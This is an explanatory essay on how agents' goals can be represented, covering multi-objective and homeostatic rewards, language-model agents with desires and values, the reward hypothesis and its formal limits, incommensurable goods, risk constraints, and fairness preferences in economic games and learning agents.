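Engineers often make an agent curious by adding a bonus for novelty to its other rewards. Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, tested whether this leads an agent to neglect its own upkeep. Their agents moved around a grid where each move used 0.1 units of energy. Some squares restored energy or physical health and others did damage, and the squares that restored the most were far from the start. The agents also earned a curiosity reward for visiting squares they had rarely seen.

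One agent maximised a weighted sum of these rewards. The other used a method called C-MORE, which combines the expected future reward for each objective, V₁, V₂ and so on, in this way:

V = −exp(−(V₁ − c₁)) − exp(−(V₂ − c₂)) − …

Each term is a penalty that grows rapidly as the objective falls behind. The constant c gives priority to an objective by making the agent treat it as further behind than it is. Al-Husaini and Rolf set c to 5 for energy and physical health and to 0 for curiosity.

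Suppose energy and curiosity are both at 2. Raising energy to 3 improves V by 12.7, while raising curiosity to 3 improves it by 0.09, so energy is about 148 times as important at that point. If energy were at 7 instead, one more unit of either would be worth the same. The method works almost like a fixed order of priority when the agent is in trouble, and more like weighing objectives against each other when it is safe. It also lets one action serve two objectives, which is impossible in designs where an urgent behaviour blocks the others.

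Each agent ran for 100,000 steps in ten trials. The table gives the percentage of steps at which its running total for an objective was clearly negative. In some runs, al-Husaini and Rolf combined energy and physical health into one measure to make the task easier for the weighted sum.

| Grid and objective | Weighted sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|
| Small, combined measure | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| Small, energy | 96.5 | 1.7 |
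| Small, physical health | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Large, combined measure | 91.4 | 2.2 |
| Large, energy | 96.8 | 9.9 |
| Large, physical health | 57.5 | 2.2 |

Despite its caution, C-MORE found the richest squares faster and more consistently in the small grid and explored about as well in the large one.

The comparison is weaker evidence against weighted sums in general. Al-Husaini and Rolf don't report the weights they used. Their formula allows a curiosity reward of nearly 8 at a single step, while the best square gives 3 units of energy, so with equal weights the sum would favour exploring. A much smaller weight on curiosity might have kept the agent healthy, but the designer would have had to find that weight, and it could have been too small to encourage exploration once the agent was safe.

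### Language models that plan a day

Language models make it possible to give an agent desires in words. *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents D2A, an agent that lives in a simulated house described in text. D2A has 11 desires, including food, sleep, cleanliness, company and spiritual satisfaction. Each has a current level from 0 to 10 and a target that depends on the character's personality. The target for company is 7 for a slightly sociable character and 9 for an extremely sociable one.

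At each step, each desire's level may drop by one point. The language model turns the numbers into descriptions (2 out of 10 for food becomes "nearly starved"), proposes three activities, predicts how each would leave the character feeling and picks the best. After the activity, it updates the levels, so a good meal might raise food from 2 to 8. The model weighs the desires against each other using its own judgement rather than a formula.

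Wang and colleagues compared D2A with three other agents that ran on the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. ReAct reasons before each action, LLMob infers likely activities from a character's profile, and BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks in order of priority. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read pairs of activity sequences and judged which sequence in each pair was more human-like. D2A won 85 per cent of its comparisons with ReAct, 72 per cent with LLMob and 66 per cent with BabyAGI. Human judges largely agreed with GPT-4o on a sample of 19 pairs.

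Behaving like a human is not evidence of choosing well, since people often choose badly, though it is a reasonable goal for a game character. Wang and colleagues also measured dissatisfaction, the total amount by which desires fell short of their targets. Over eight steps from random starting levels, D2A reduced dissatisfaction much more than the other agents did. However, the other agents could not see the desire levels on which they were scored, so the result shows mainly that an agent satisfies desires better when it knows what they are.

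In 12-step runs where every desire started at 5, D2A had no significant lead, and activity sequences written by people reduced dissatisfaction the most. D2A did better when it considered more activities at each step. Adding a plan for the next few hours made it slightly worse, perhaps because it kept to the plan after its desires had changed.

Other agents of this kind draw on different theories. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) lists CVA and ASVO. CVA checks possible actions with a component trained on human data. ASVO is based on social value orientation, a measure of how much weight people give to what others receive.

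### Trading off abstract values

D2A mostly responds to unmet desires. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ValuePlanner, a system designed to also pursue lasting values, such as achievement, when nothing is urgent. It starts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, some of which conflict, such as stimulation and security.

Zhang and colleagues reduced Schwartz's list of values to seven for an agent living alone in a house. They dropped power, tradition and universalism, and split security into bodily and environmental security. They merged benevolence and conformity into "stewardship", and replaced self-direction with "enrichment", the value of doing everyday things well. These changes are practical, but they leave little of the original theory for the results to support. Psychologists haven't settled on a list either, and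 Schwartz later expanded his to 19 values.

The agent's personality is a set of fixed weights, one for each value, and the agent tries to maximize the weighted sum of its gains over the whole day. The gains depend on its condition, so an exhausted agent sleeps first even if it gives achievement a high weight. A language model proposes a list of subgoals, such as a filled cup or a tidy room, and a second component, the critic, suggests improvements for up to four rounds. A symbolic planner, a program that searches for valid actions using explicit rules, then works out the steps or reports that no plan exists. After each success, the language model looks for ways to combine the remaining subgoals.

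The tests used five personalities, each with two starting conditions. An evaluator, also a language model, scored each agent's weighted gain and inferred the agent's values from its actions. It then compared the ranking of the inferred values with the true ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Agent | Value gain | Match with personality | Types of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
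| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

All the agents received descriptions of the seven values, which makes this a fairer test than the one for D2A. In a separate study, 13 people judged which agent had better served each value, and their judgements agreed well with the evaluator's scores. ValuePlanner's higher gain is therefore probably real by the standard Zhang and colleagues chose. But its actions matched its personality no better than the other agents' actions matched theirs. It may have fitted more worthwhile activities into the day without being better at deciding which of them mattered most to it.

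Much of ValuePlanner's lead over D2A came from the critic, which is designed to increase the same weighted gain that the evaluator measures. Without the critic, ValuePlanner's score fell from 17.08 to 12.42, barely more than D2A's. Removing the step that revises the remaining subgoals raised the score to 18.30, although this difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues kept the step because it made the agent's behaviour more coherent, which they say the value score does not fully capture.

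## Can a single number capture everything an agent wants?

C-MORE and ValuePlanner both start with several values and end with one number, which the agent tries to maximise. Reinforcement learning rests on a similar idea, the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. According to this hypothesis, we can describe any goal as maximising the expected total of some number the agent receives. The number need not be money, so the hypothesis applies to hunger and curiosity as well as profit. But if some goals can't take this form, an engineer who writes a reward for one of them will build an agent with a different goal.

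### What the hypothesis requires

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which goals a single number can capture. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full sequence of what the agent observes and does. When chance is involved, the agent compares lotteries over histories.

The first four conditions are the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. An agent that meets them has a utility for every history. The designer can then make rewards add up to that utility by rewarding each step with the amount it raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened since the agent was switched on. Standard learning methods need a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

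A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Take a step t and two possible futures, A and B. Putting t in front of both must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

The factor can vary from step to step, but it can't depend on which futures follow. An axiom about preferences can't mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues express the condition as indifference between two lotteries:

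| Lottery | With probability 1/(1 + γ) | With probability γ/(1 + γ) |
|---|---|---|
| First | t, then A | B |
| Second | t, then B | A |

Suppose t is an hour's wait, which is worth nothing in itself, and A and B are delivery jobs worth 10 and 6. If γ is 0.8, the wait reduces their values to 8 and 4.8. The first lottery is worth 0.556 × 8 + 0.444 × 6 = 7.11, and the second is worth 0.556 × 4.8 + 0.444 × 10 = 7.11. If γ is 1, both lotteries have even odds, and the robot must be indifferent to which job it delays.

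Bowling and colleagues proved that an agent's preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that the agent ranks lotteries by the average of

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where h is the rest of the history. Applying this formula one step at a time gives the usual discounted sum. An empty history has a utility of 0, so the designer can freely choose the unit of reward but not its zero point. Adding 1 to the reward for every step could change the agent's preferences, for instance by making longer histories more attractive.

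Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, started from a condition that is easier to grasp. An agent is memoryless if its past never changes the order in which it ranks the futures open to it. Together with the first four axioms, this gives

u(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t)·u(h)

where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number, including one above 1. Suppose the delivery robot signs a contract that gives away half its later fees. Jobs that were worth 10 and 6 are now worth 5 and 3. The robot ranks them as before, but the gap has halved, so signing has a multiplier of 0.5. A plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires the stronger condition that nothing in the past changes the size of such gaps. An engineer could also avoid the multiplier by including the contract in the description of the robot's situation and setting separate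 rewards for jobs with and without it.

### Goals that depend on the past

Suppose the robot meets two customers in turn, and its owner wants exactly one of them to get a free umbrella. At the second meeting, the robot should keep the umbrella if it gave one to the first customer, and hand it over otherwise. If the description of the second meeting leaves out the first, no Markov reward can express this goal, because the reward for giving would have to be lower than the reward for keeping if the first customer got an umbrella, and higher if not. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a more general result. For any finite environment, policies can be divided into good and bad in some way that no Markov reward can match by scoring every good policy above every bad one.

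The usual reply is to enlarge the state description. If the robot's state at the second meeting includes whether it has already given away an umbrella, a reward of 1 for the right action is enough. The larger description takes more memory and learning time. A record of which of 30 customers have had umbrellas has 2³⁰ possible values, more than a billion, and a simple learner has to find the right action for each one separately. If only the number of umbrellas given away matters, 31 values are enough, so designers who know which parts of the past are relevant can save much of that memory and time.

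Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a suitable reward exists when the goal is to follow one particular policy, because the designer can give 1 for the action that policy would choose and −1 for any other. But this helps only a designer who already knows the best policy. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept that such a reward works for policies that pick a definite action in each situation. They argue that the reward should also rank mediocre policies correctly, since learning agents rarely find the best policy in a complex environment.

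Skalse and Abate prove that, by this standard, a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, it can't express a strict order of priority, a preference for improving whichever objective is furthest behind, or the goal of maximising one objective while keeping another above a limit. C-MORE's formula is not a weighted sum, so a Markov reward can't express it either.

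They prove a similar result about risk. When the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a total that always equals the logarithm of another reward's total. A robot therefore can't apply Bernoulli's logarithmic rule to its total earnings unless it keeps track of them. If its situation includes its earnings so far, x, and it doesn't discount, rewards of log((x + fee)/x) for each fee add up to the right utility. Abel and Ho note that tracking a running total also allows goals such as keeping a sum within a range.

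A larger state description doesn't help so easily with an instruction such as "always be able to return to your charger". The instruction is about what the robot could do, whether or not it ever goes back. An engineer who knows the town well can write a reward that penalises every place the robot can't return from. But that list of places changes when a bridge closes, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward expresses a goal of this kind in every environment.

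### Goods without a common measure

Incommensurable goods "lack a common measure" (Chang, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, 2013). If an agent can't compare two such goods, its preferences are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) cites a case from Jean-Paul Sartre in which a young man must choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Free French forces.

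Suppose a man is choosing between staying and joining the Free French, and he thinks neither option is better. The small-improvement argument suggests that the two options may still not be equally good. If they were, any slight improvement to one would make it the better choice. But when the Free French offer him a warm coat, he still can't decide, even though he would rather join with the coat than without it. Single numbers can't represent these preferences. If staying and joining are both worth 50, joining with a coat is worth slightly more than 50, so he should join.

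Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that writing a reward function rules out incomparable options from the start. However, philosophers disagree about whether the small improvement argument shows that two options are incomparable. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that it can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the words "better than". Chang thinks the options can be compared but stand in a fourth relation, parity, rather than being better, worse or equal. Other philosophers think that one option is better, or the two are equal, and the person choosing doesn't know which.

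If the last view is right, a single number would still be enough, because he could treat his own values as one more uncertainty and maximise expected utility. But this view doesn't easily explain why he is still undecided when the coat is added. Suppose joining is worth 50, and staying is equally likely to be worth 40 or 60. The expected values are equal, so adding the coat should be enough to settle his choice. If they were unequal, he would already have a preference without the coat. To explain his indecision, we would also have to suppose that he can't work out the probabilities.

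Some economists would reply that people in his position do choose, so they must have a common scale. Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, calls this circular. A utility function is meant to explain choices, and one inferred from a single choice explains nothing unless it also predicts the next. Edmonds compares an agent that wants both income and love with a chess player who judges a position by the number of pieces, the control of central squares and the time left, and trades these off differently from game to game. The comparison is poor because all these indicators serve the goal of winning, so the chance of winning is a common measure for them. Income and love have no such shared purpose, unless one assumes that both serve happiness.

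When an agent learns from the pooled preferences of several people, a single number for each option may also fail to capture those preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of people prefer the first of three answers to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. No reward can match all three majorities, because the first answer would have to score higher than itself. Pooled preferences can violate transitivity in this way even if each person's preferences are consistent, for instance if a third of them rank the answers 1, 2, 3, another third 2, 3, 1 and the rest 3, 1, 2.

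### When survival outranks any sum of money

Suppose a robot puts its own survival before any sum of money. It prefers a safe £10 to a safe £6, and a safe £6 to being destroyed. Continuity requires that some gamble between £10 and destruction be exactly as good to the robot as the safe £6, but no such gamble exists. The robot takes the £6 even when the gamble gives a 99.9999 per cent chance of £10, and switches only when the £10 is certain.

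The philosopher James Griffin called this kind of priority "trumping". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* also describes his weaker version, "discontinuity", in which once an agent has enough of one good, it values any amount of another more than any further amount of the first. A robot fits this description if it takes risks for money only until it can pay for its repairs.

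A designer can represent strict priority with two numbers instead of one. The agent compares chances of survival first and considers money only if those chances are equal. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, defend such lexicographic utilities for rules that an agent should never trade off against its task. The drawback is that the lower-priority value hardly ever affects the agent's choice, as with the delivery robot that would never leave its charger.

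The alternative is to keep one number and put a very large weight on survival. Suppose no job pays more than £100, and the risks of any two jobs are either equal or differ by at least 1 in 100,000. If survival is worth more than £10 million to the robot, it will make the same choices as a robot that gives survival strict priority. Outside those limits, the robot can again trade survival for money, and it will accept certain destruction for a large enough prize. A large weight also magnifies errors in the robot's risk estimates. At £10 million, an error of one in a million changes a job's value by £10, more than the £8 fee the robot was offered for crossing town.

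A large weight on survival can pick out the right policy without ranking all the others correctly. An agent can make the difference in risk between two options as small as it likes by randomising between policies, so whatever the weight, the sum puts some policies in the wrong order. But few agents need to give survival strict priority. People who call life priceless still cross a busy road to save £2, and it's hard to see that as a mistake.

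### Food within a risk budget

An animal can forage in the open, where it finds 10 units of food a day and has a 2 per cent chance of being killed, or stay in its burrow, where it has 2 units and no risk. It wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk to 1 per cent a day. Foraging every day would break the limit, and staying in every day would yield only 2 units. The best policy is to toss a coin each morning to decide whether to forage, which brings an average of 6 units a day at an average risk of 1 per cent.

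These preferences violate independence, because mixing both options with the same alternative reverses the animal's preference. The animal prefers staying in to foraging, because foraging's risk is over the limit. If each option is mixed half and half with staying in, the first is still staying in, with 2 units of food. The second becomes the coin toss, with 6 units and an acceptable risk, so the animal prefers it.

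No single reward makes the coin toss the only best policy. If the reward is food minus a penalty for risk, the coin toss scores halfway between foraging and staying in, so it can never beat both. A designer can at most make all three tie, by setting the penalty at 400 per unit of risk. Foraging is then worth 10 − 0.02 × 400 = 2, the same as staying in, and the animal has no reason to prefer one mixture over another.

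The designer can instead treat the limit as a constraint. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) describes decision problems in which the agent maximises one reward function while others restrict its policies. He thinks many problems are easiest to state this way. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) place these problems in a wider class of goals that depend on how often the agent visits each situation. They show that no fixed reward function can express that class.

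An economist can fairly answer that the constraint still implies an exchange rate between food and risk. If the limit rose from 1 to 1.1 per cent, the animal could forage on 55 per cent of days and get 0.4 more units of food, so the rate is 0.4/0.001 = 400 units of food per unit of risk. But this rate depends on the environment. If food in the open doubled to 20 units, an animal with a fixed penalty of 400 would go out every day and face twice the permitted risk. If it fell to 9 units, the same animal would never go out. An animal with the constraint would forage half the time in both cases. A constraint therefore suits a designer who knows how much risk is acceptable but not what food will be worth.

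The limit also has drawbacks. The designer needs special algorithms, and the agent will reject a plan that is slightly over the limit no matter how much food it offers. On mornings when the coin toss means going out, the animal faces a 2 per cent risk and would refuse to go if it applied its limit afresh, so it has to stick to a plan that it would no longer choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or judge its options by more than their consequences.

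This objection is weaker when the limit applies to a group. An owner who can accept losing 1 per cent of fifty robots a day can send out twenty-five of them. Instead of tossing a coin, a single animal could count its trips and allow itself 50 in 100 days. If its state description included the count, an ordinary reward for food and a heavy penalty for the 51st trip would be enough to produce this behaviour.

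### The argument from evolution

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) think living things routinely have goals that no scalar reward can represent. They accept that having several needs does not show this, since a drive formula can combine the needs and the state description can account for weights that change with circumstances. Their argument relies on two of the axioms.

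One argument against completeness is that evolution produces species in separate niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and neither ranks above the other. That seems right about evolution, but it doesn't show that any organism has incomplete preferences, because a grasshopper never has to choose which species to be.

Hamidi and Deacon's argument about independence is better. They see a drive as a minimum to satisfy because bodily variables have lethal limits, as in the case of the animal with a risk budget. But a lethal limit doesn't by itself create a budget. An animal could give death a very low utility and weigh it against food in the ordinary way, and one that maximised its expected number of offspring would do this. To support their view, an experiment would have to show animals holding their risk steady as the food on offer became richer. Hamidi and Deacon also cite simulations in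 which agents with several competing "selves" outperformed agents with one reward in changing environments. These suggest that separate objectives can help an agent learn, which is compatible with a single number describing what it wants.

### Combining before or after averaging

A designer who keeps several measures still has to decide when to combine them. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) distinguish three procedures in *It's a matter of timescale*. The agent can combine the measures at every step and add up the results, combine the totals for each complete run and then average over runs, or average each measure's total over runs and then combine the averages.

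Suppose an agent needs both food and water, and its utility is whichever amount is smaller, since a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. It compares three plans for a two-hour trip. The first brings 3 units of each every hour. The second brings 10 units of food in the first hour and 10 of water in the second. The third brings either 24 units of food or 24 of water, depending on a coin toss.

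| Plan | Combine each hour, then add | Combine each trip, then average | Average over trips, then combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of each every hour | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Food, then water | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Each procedure picks a different plan. The coin toss scores highest in the last column because it brings an average of 12 units of each good, although every trip leaves the agent with none of one of them. If utility were a weighted sum with a weight of one half on each good, the plans would score 6, 10 and 12 under all three procedures.

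The right procedure depends on when the goods matter. An agent that can store what it collects over hundreds of trips should average first. The same applies to the company in Mertens and colleagues' example, which processes many videos and cares about its average speed and power use. A patient who will have a treatment only once should care about the average utility of single outcomes. Combining at every step suits harms that happen at once, such as injuries in a car crash.

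The three procedures also differ in which axioms they satisfy. Combining at each step gives an ordinary Markov reward. Combining at the end of each trip satisfies the first four axioms, but the agent has to keep running totals. Averaging before combining can violate independence, as the risk budget does.

Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem may need all three. In their example, three employees share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance, and the utility function drops steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. The most skilled employee receives about 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, which is safe on any one day but comes to 525 over a 30-day month. Giving the task to the next most skilled employee on some days reduces that total, but exposes the second employee to about 28 on each of those days. Someone who plans the rota on only one timescale can therefore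 miss a serious harm on another.

### Can incomplete preferences guide a rational choice?

Boot (2017) asks how anyone could justify choosing between two options when each is better by a different value and the values are incommensurable. One approach, which goes back to Robert Aumann in 1962, gives the agent a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another only if the first has higher utility under every function in the set.

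The worker in the previous section had to choose between job A (£36,000 and 20 days' leave) and job B (£34,000 and 35 days). Suppose the worker can say only that a day off is worth between £100 and £200. A compromise job then becomes available, with £35,000 and 27 days.

| Job | Total if a day is worth £100 | £133 | £200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £38,000 | £38,667 | £40,000 |
| B | £37,500 | £38,667 | £41,000 |
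| Compromise | £37,700 | £38,600 | £40,400 |

The worker has no preference between A and B. Adding £100 to B's salary doesn't create one, because A is still better if a day off is worth £100. This is the small-improvement pattern. The worker's preferences still give some guidance, since the worker should never choose a job with B's salary and only 30 days' leave when B is available.

Theorists disagree about whether the worker may take the compromise. Aumann's rule permits any option that no single alternative beats at every value of a day off, so it permits the compromise. A stricter rule permits only options that are best at some value of a day off, so it excludes the compromise, which is never best.

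Incomplete preferences can also lead to losses. Suppose the worker has an offer of job B with the extra £100. It is permissible to swap this for job A, and then to swap A for job B without the extra £100, which leaves the worker with the same job for £100 a year less. The worker can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option already given up, but this requires remembering past offers.

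A critic of incomplete preferences could say that the worker should pick a figure, such as £150 a day. The worker would then never choose anything that the incomplete preferences forbid, or make the losing pair of swaps. This argument is strong when an agent acts only for itself, because picking a figure leaves it no worse off by its own standards.

This argument is less persuasive when one agent has to learn what another wants. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who must choose between incomparable options and weighs the competing values a little differently each time. If the value the worker placed on a day off varied evenly between £100 and £200, the worker would choose job A about a third of the time and job B otherwise. An observer who assumed complete preferences would treat the reversals as errors. Benavoli and colleagues observe that the people whose preferences help to train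 language models usually have to pick one of two answers, and they recommend letting people report that they can't compare them. An assistant choosing a job for the worker would then ask before accepting either offer, whereas an assistant that valued a day off at exactly £150 would take job B.

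## How does an agent that values only money behave?

An agent that values only money can compare any two options by their expected balance in pounds, and it picks the option with the higher one. It values each extra pound equally, however much it already has, whereas Bernoulli argued that a ducat matters more to a poor man than to a rich one. Economists have long used a similar agent as a model of people, and some companies now tell language models to run a business for profit.

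### Self-interest, sympathy and commitment

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest. He thought real people were mostly "impure" egoists, but that the principle was close enough to the truth in war and trade. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, asks why economists kept building on a premise that one of its main users thought was false.

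One reason is that they were asking only whether a market of selfish traders could produce a good result. Edgeworth showed that, under certain assumptions, competitive trade ends at a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses, and where no group could do better by trading only among themselves. Sen accepts the result but points out that someone who starts with nothing may also end with nothing.

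The other reason is that utility can be defined so that whatever a person consistently chooses serves it. Under that definition, a miser and a devoted altruist both maximise their own utility. Sen calls this "definitional egoism". It makes the theory hard to refute, but the theory no longer implies that anyone is selfish.

In *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, Peacock (2019) examines three motives that Sen distinguishes. Someone who acts from self-interest aims at their own welfare. Someone who acts from sympathy does so because another person's welfare affects their own, as when knowing about torture makes them feel sick. Sen considers such actions egoistic in an important sense, because the person acts to feel better. Someone who acts from commitment has a reason that doesn't depend on their own welfare. A committed act may also be the best one for the person who does it, so the test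 is whether they would have done it even if it weren't.

Suppose a customer asks a vending business for a $3 refund on a stale sandwich, and nobody will check whether the business pays. An agent that values only money keeps the $3. A sympathetic agent might subtract the customer's loss, multiplied by some weight w, so that keeping the money is worth 3 − 3w. It pays only if w is above 1. If w equals 1, the agent values the customer's dollars as much as its own and is indifferent, because the refund only moves money between them. A committed agent pays because it owes the money.

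The Possessor was sympathetic in roughly this sense when it shared food once its Partner's hunger was part of its own drive. Commitment is harder to build in. Sen thought commitment requires more than one ranking of options, and *Rational Fools* proposes "metarankings", or rankings of rankings. The vending agent might rank actions by profit and also by honesty, and have a metaranking that puts the honesty ranking first. Sen thought a person with a single all-purpose ranking would be close to a "social moron", a phrase quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012).

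A decision theorist could keep a single ranking by including "kept money it owed" in the outcome. But that utility would no longer measure the agent's own welfare, which is much of Sen's point.

### Refusing free money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split £100 with a responder. Both get their shares if the responder accepts, and nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who values only money should accept £1, and a proposer who values only money and expects this should offer no more.

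People rarely play this way. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) collects 875 offers from earlier experiments. Of these, 71 per cent were between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, and only 3.8 per cent were below 20 per cent. Responders often refused low offers. In an Indonesian experiment where the stake was about three months' income, 57 per cent of offers were still between 40 and 50 per cent of the stake.

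Fehr and Schmidt explain this by supposing that some people dislike unequal outcomes. If x is the agent's own money and y is the other player's, the agent's utility is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The weight α measures how much the agent dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α. An agent with β equal to 1 would be willing to throw away £1 just to reduce its lead, which they find implausible. With more than two players, the agent averages its gaps with the other players.

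Suppose the proposer offers £20 and keeps £80. A responder with α equal to 1 values this at 20 − 1 × 60 = −40. Refusing leaves both players with nothing and has a utility of 0, so the responder refuses. For an offer of s, the gap between the players' shares is 100 − 2s, and the responder accepts when s − α(100 − 2s) is at least 0. The lowest acceptable offer is therefore 100α/(1 + 2α).

| Weight on being behind (α) | Value of a £20 offer | Lowest acceptable offer |
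|---|---|---|
| 0 (counts only money) | 20 | Any |
| 1/3 | 0 | £20 |
| 1 | −40 | About £33 |
| 4 | −220 | About £44 |

Refusing £20 is subjectively rational for a responder with α equal to 1, although it costs the two players £100 between them. The responder's dislike of inequality can also earn them more money in the long run, but only if the proposer knows about it. A proposer who counts only money and knows the responder's α will offer £34 in whole pounds, compared with £1 to a responder known to count only money. If the proposer guesses wrongly and offers £20, both get nothing.

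Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of the formula to keep the model simple enough for games with many players. They accept that intentions matter, and that people treat a stingy offer differently when they think the proposer meant well.

Their model also explains why fair-minded people can look selfish in a market. In experiments in four countries, nine proposers competed to make a deal with one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. Within about six rounds, competition had pushed the winning offer up to almost the whole sum. A proposer who dislikes inequality can't prevent it by holding back, because another proposer will win instead, so each may as well try to win. When several responders competed for one proposer's offer, 71 per cent of them were willing to accept an offer of zero by the last round.

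An observer who saw only these markets would conclude that everyone valued only money. Fehr and Schmidt expect fairness to matter more when an individual can punish an unfair partner, as an employee can by working less hard when wages are low.

### Learning agents that share a resource

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave artificial agents the same two dislikes. Five agents moved around a grid and learned by trial and error to collect apples, each of which gave the agent that picked it a reward of 1. In the game Cleanup, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clear waste from a river. In Harvest, apples grew back only near other apples, so none grew back in an area that agents had picked bare. An agent could also fine another, which reduced its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50.

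Agents that valued only their own apples failed to cooperate in either game. Hughes and colleagues then added Fehr and Schmidt's two terms to the reward. Since agents picked apples at different times, each compared running totals in which older apples gradually counted for less.

A dislike of being ahead, which the paper likens to guilt, worked well in Cleanup. When all five agents had it, two of them regularly cleared the river. A dislike of being behind, which the paper likens to envy, worked better in Harvest, where one envious agent could protect the orchard by fining agents that picked too much. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest, and envy did not increase cooperation in Cleanup.

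When the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the extra terms worked partly by giving agents an early warning of harm that would otherwise show up much later. Agents that valued only apples might have done better if they could have foreseen the loss, but they would still have been tempted to let others do the cleaning.

Envy and guilt also had drawbacks. The envious agents in Harvest lost a huge number of apples to fines. Selfish agents could easily exploit guilty ones, so guilt had to be widespread to work.

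More recent work has tried to match what people do. Jäger and Reisinger (2021), in *Can We Replicate Real Human Behaviour Using Artificial Neural Networks?*, simulated a public goods game in which each player has 20 units and can put any of them into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.4 and divides it equally. With four players, the results are as follows:

| Choices | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets |
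|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 28 | – |
| Three contribute everything | 21 | 41 |
| One contributes everything | 7 | 27 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

A player who contributes a unit gets back only 0.35, whatever the others do, so an agent that values only its own payoff contributes nothing. Four such agents get 20 each, but they would get 28 each if they all contributed everything.

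Jäger and Reisinger gave neural-network agents different mixtures of self-interest, altruism, conformity and fairness. Agents with only self-interest never contributed. Agents that wanted payoffs close to the average roughly matched what others gave. Agents with equal self-interest and altruism gave more as others gave more, up to a point, and then gave less. An earlier experiment had found all three patterns in people. The researchers chose the mixtures to reproduce these patterns, so the close fit shows that such values can explain people's choices, but not that people hold those values.

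### Testing whether choices are consistent

The consistency that decision theorists ask for has nothing to do with money, but Kampik and Nieves call it "economic rationality" in *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (2019). One requirement is that adding an option shouldn't change the agent's preference between existing options.

Shoppers in one study broke this rule. A grocery sold two brands of baked beans in cans of the same size, and the cheaper brand had 19 per cent of sales. The shop then added a smaller can of the cheaper brand at the same price as its ordinary can. Almost nobody bought the small can, but the brand's share rose to 33 per cent. Kampik and Nieves suggest that AI systems should perhaps follow the rule, since another agent could otherwise change their decisions by bringing up irrelevant options. But the rule may be too strict for some purposes, since Sen's polite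 guest, who took the medium apple until the large one was gone, would also break it.

Budget tests look for inconsistency when prices change. Suppose a buyer has £12 a day to spend on apples and pears:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 apples and 5 pears |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 5 apples and 2 pears |

On Monday the buyer could have bought Tuesday's basket for £9, with £3 left for more fruit, and on Tuesday they could have bought Monday's basket for £9. If the buyer always wants more of both fruits and their tastes haven't changed, no utility function fits both choices. Economists measure how serious this conflict is by shrinking the budgets until the conflict disappears. Here that happens just below £9, so the buyer scores 9/12, or 0.75, where 1 means perfectly consistent.

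In *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave this kind of test to an early OpenAI language model, with choices about risk, time, food and sharing money with others. Its choices were largely consistent, more so than those of people who took the same test. But its consistency depended on how the researchers worded the choices, so newer models may not be consistent in every setting.

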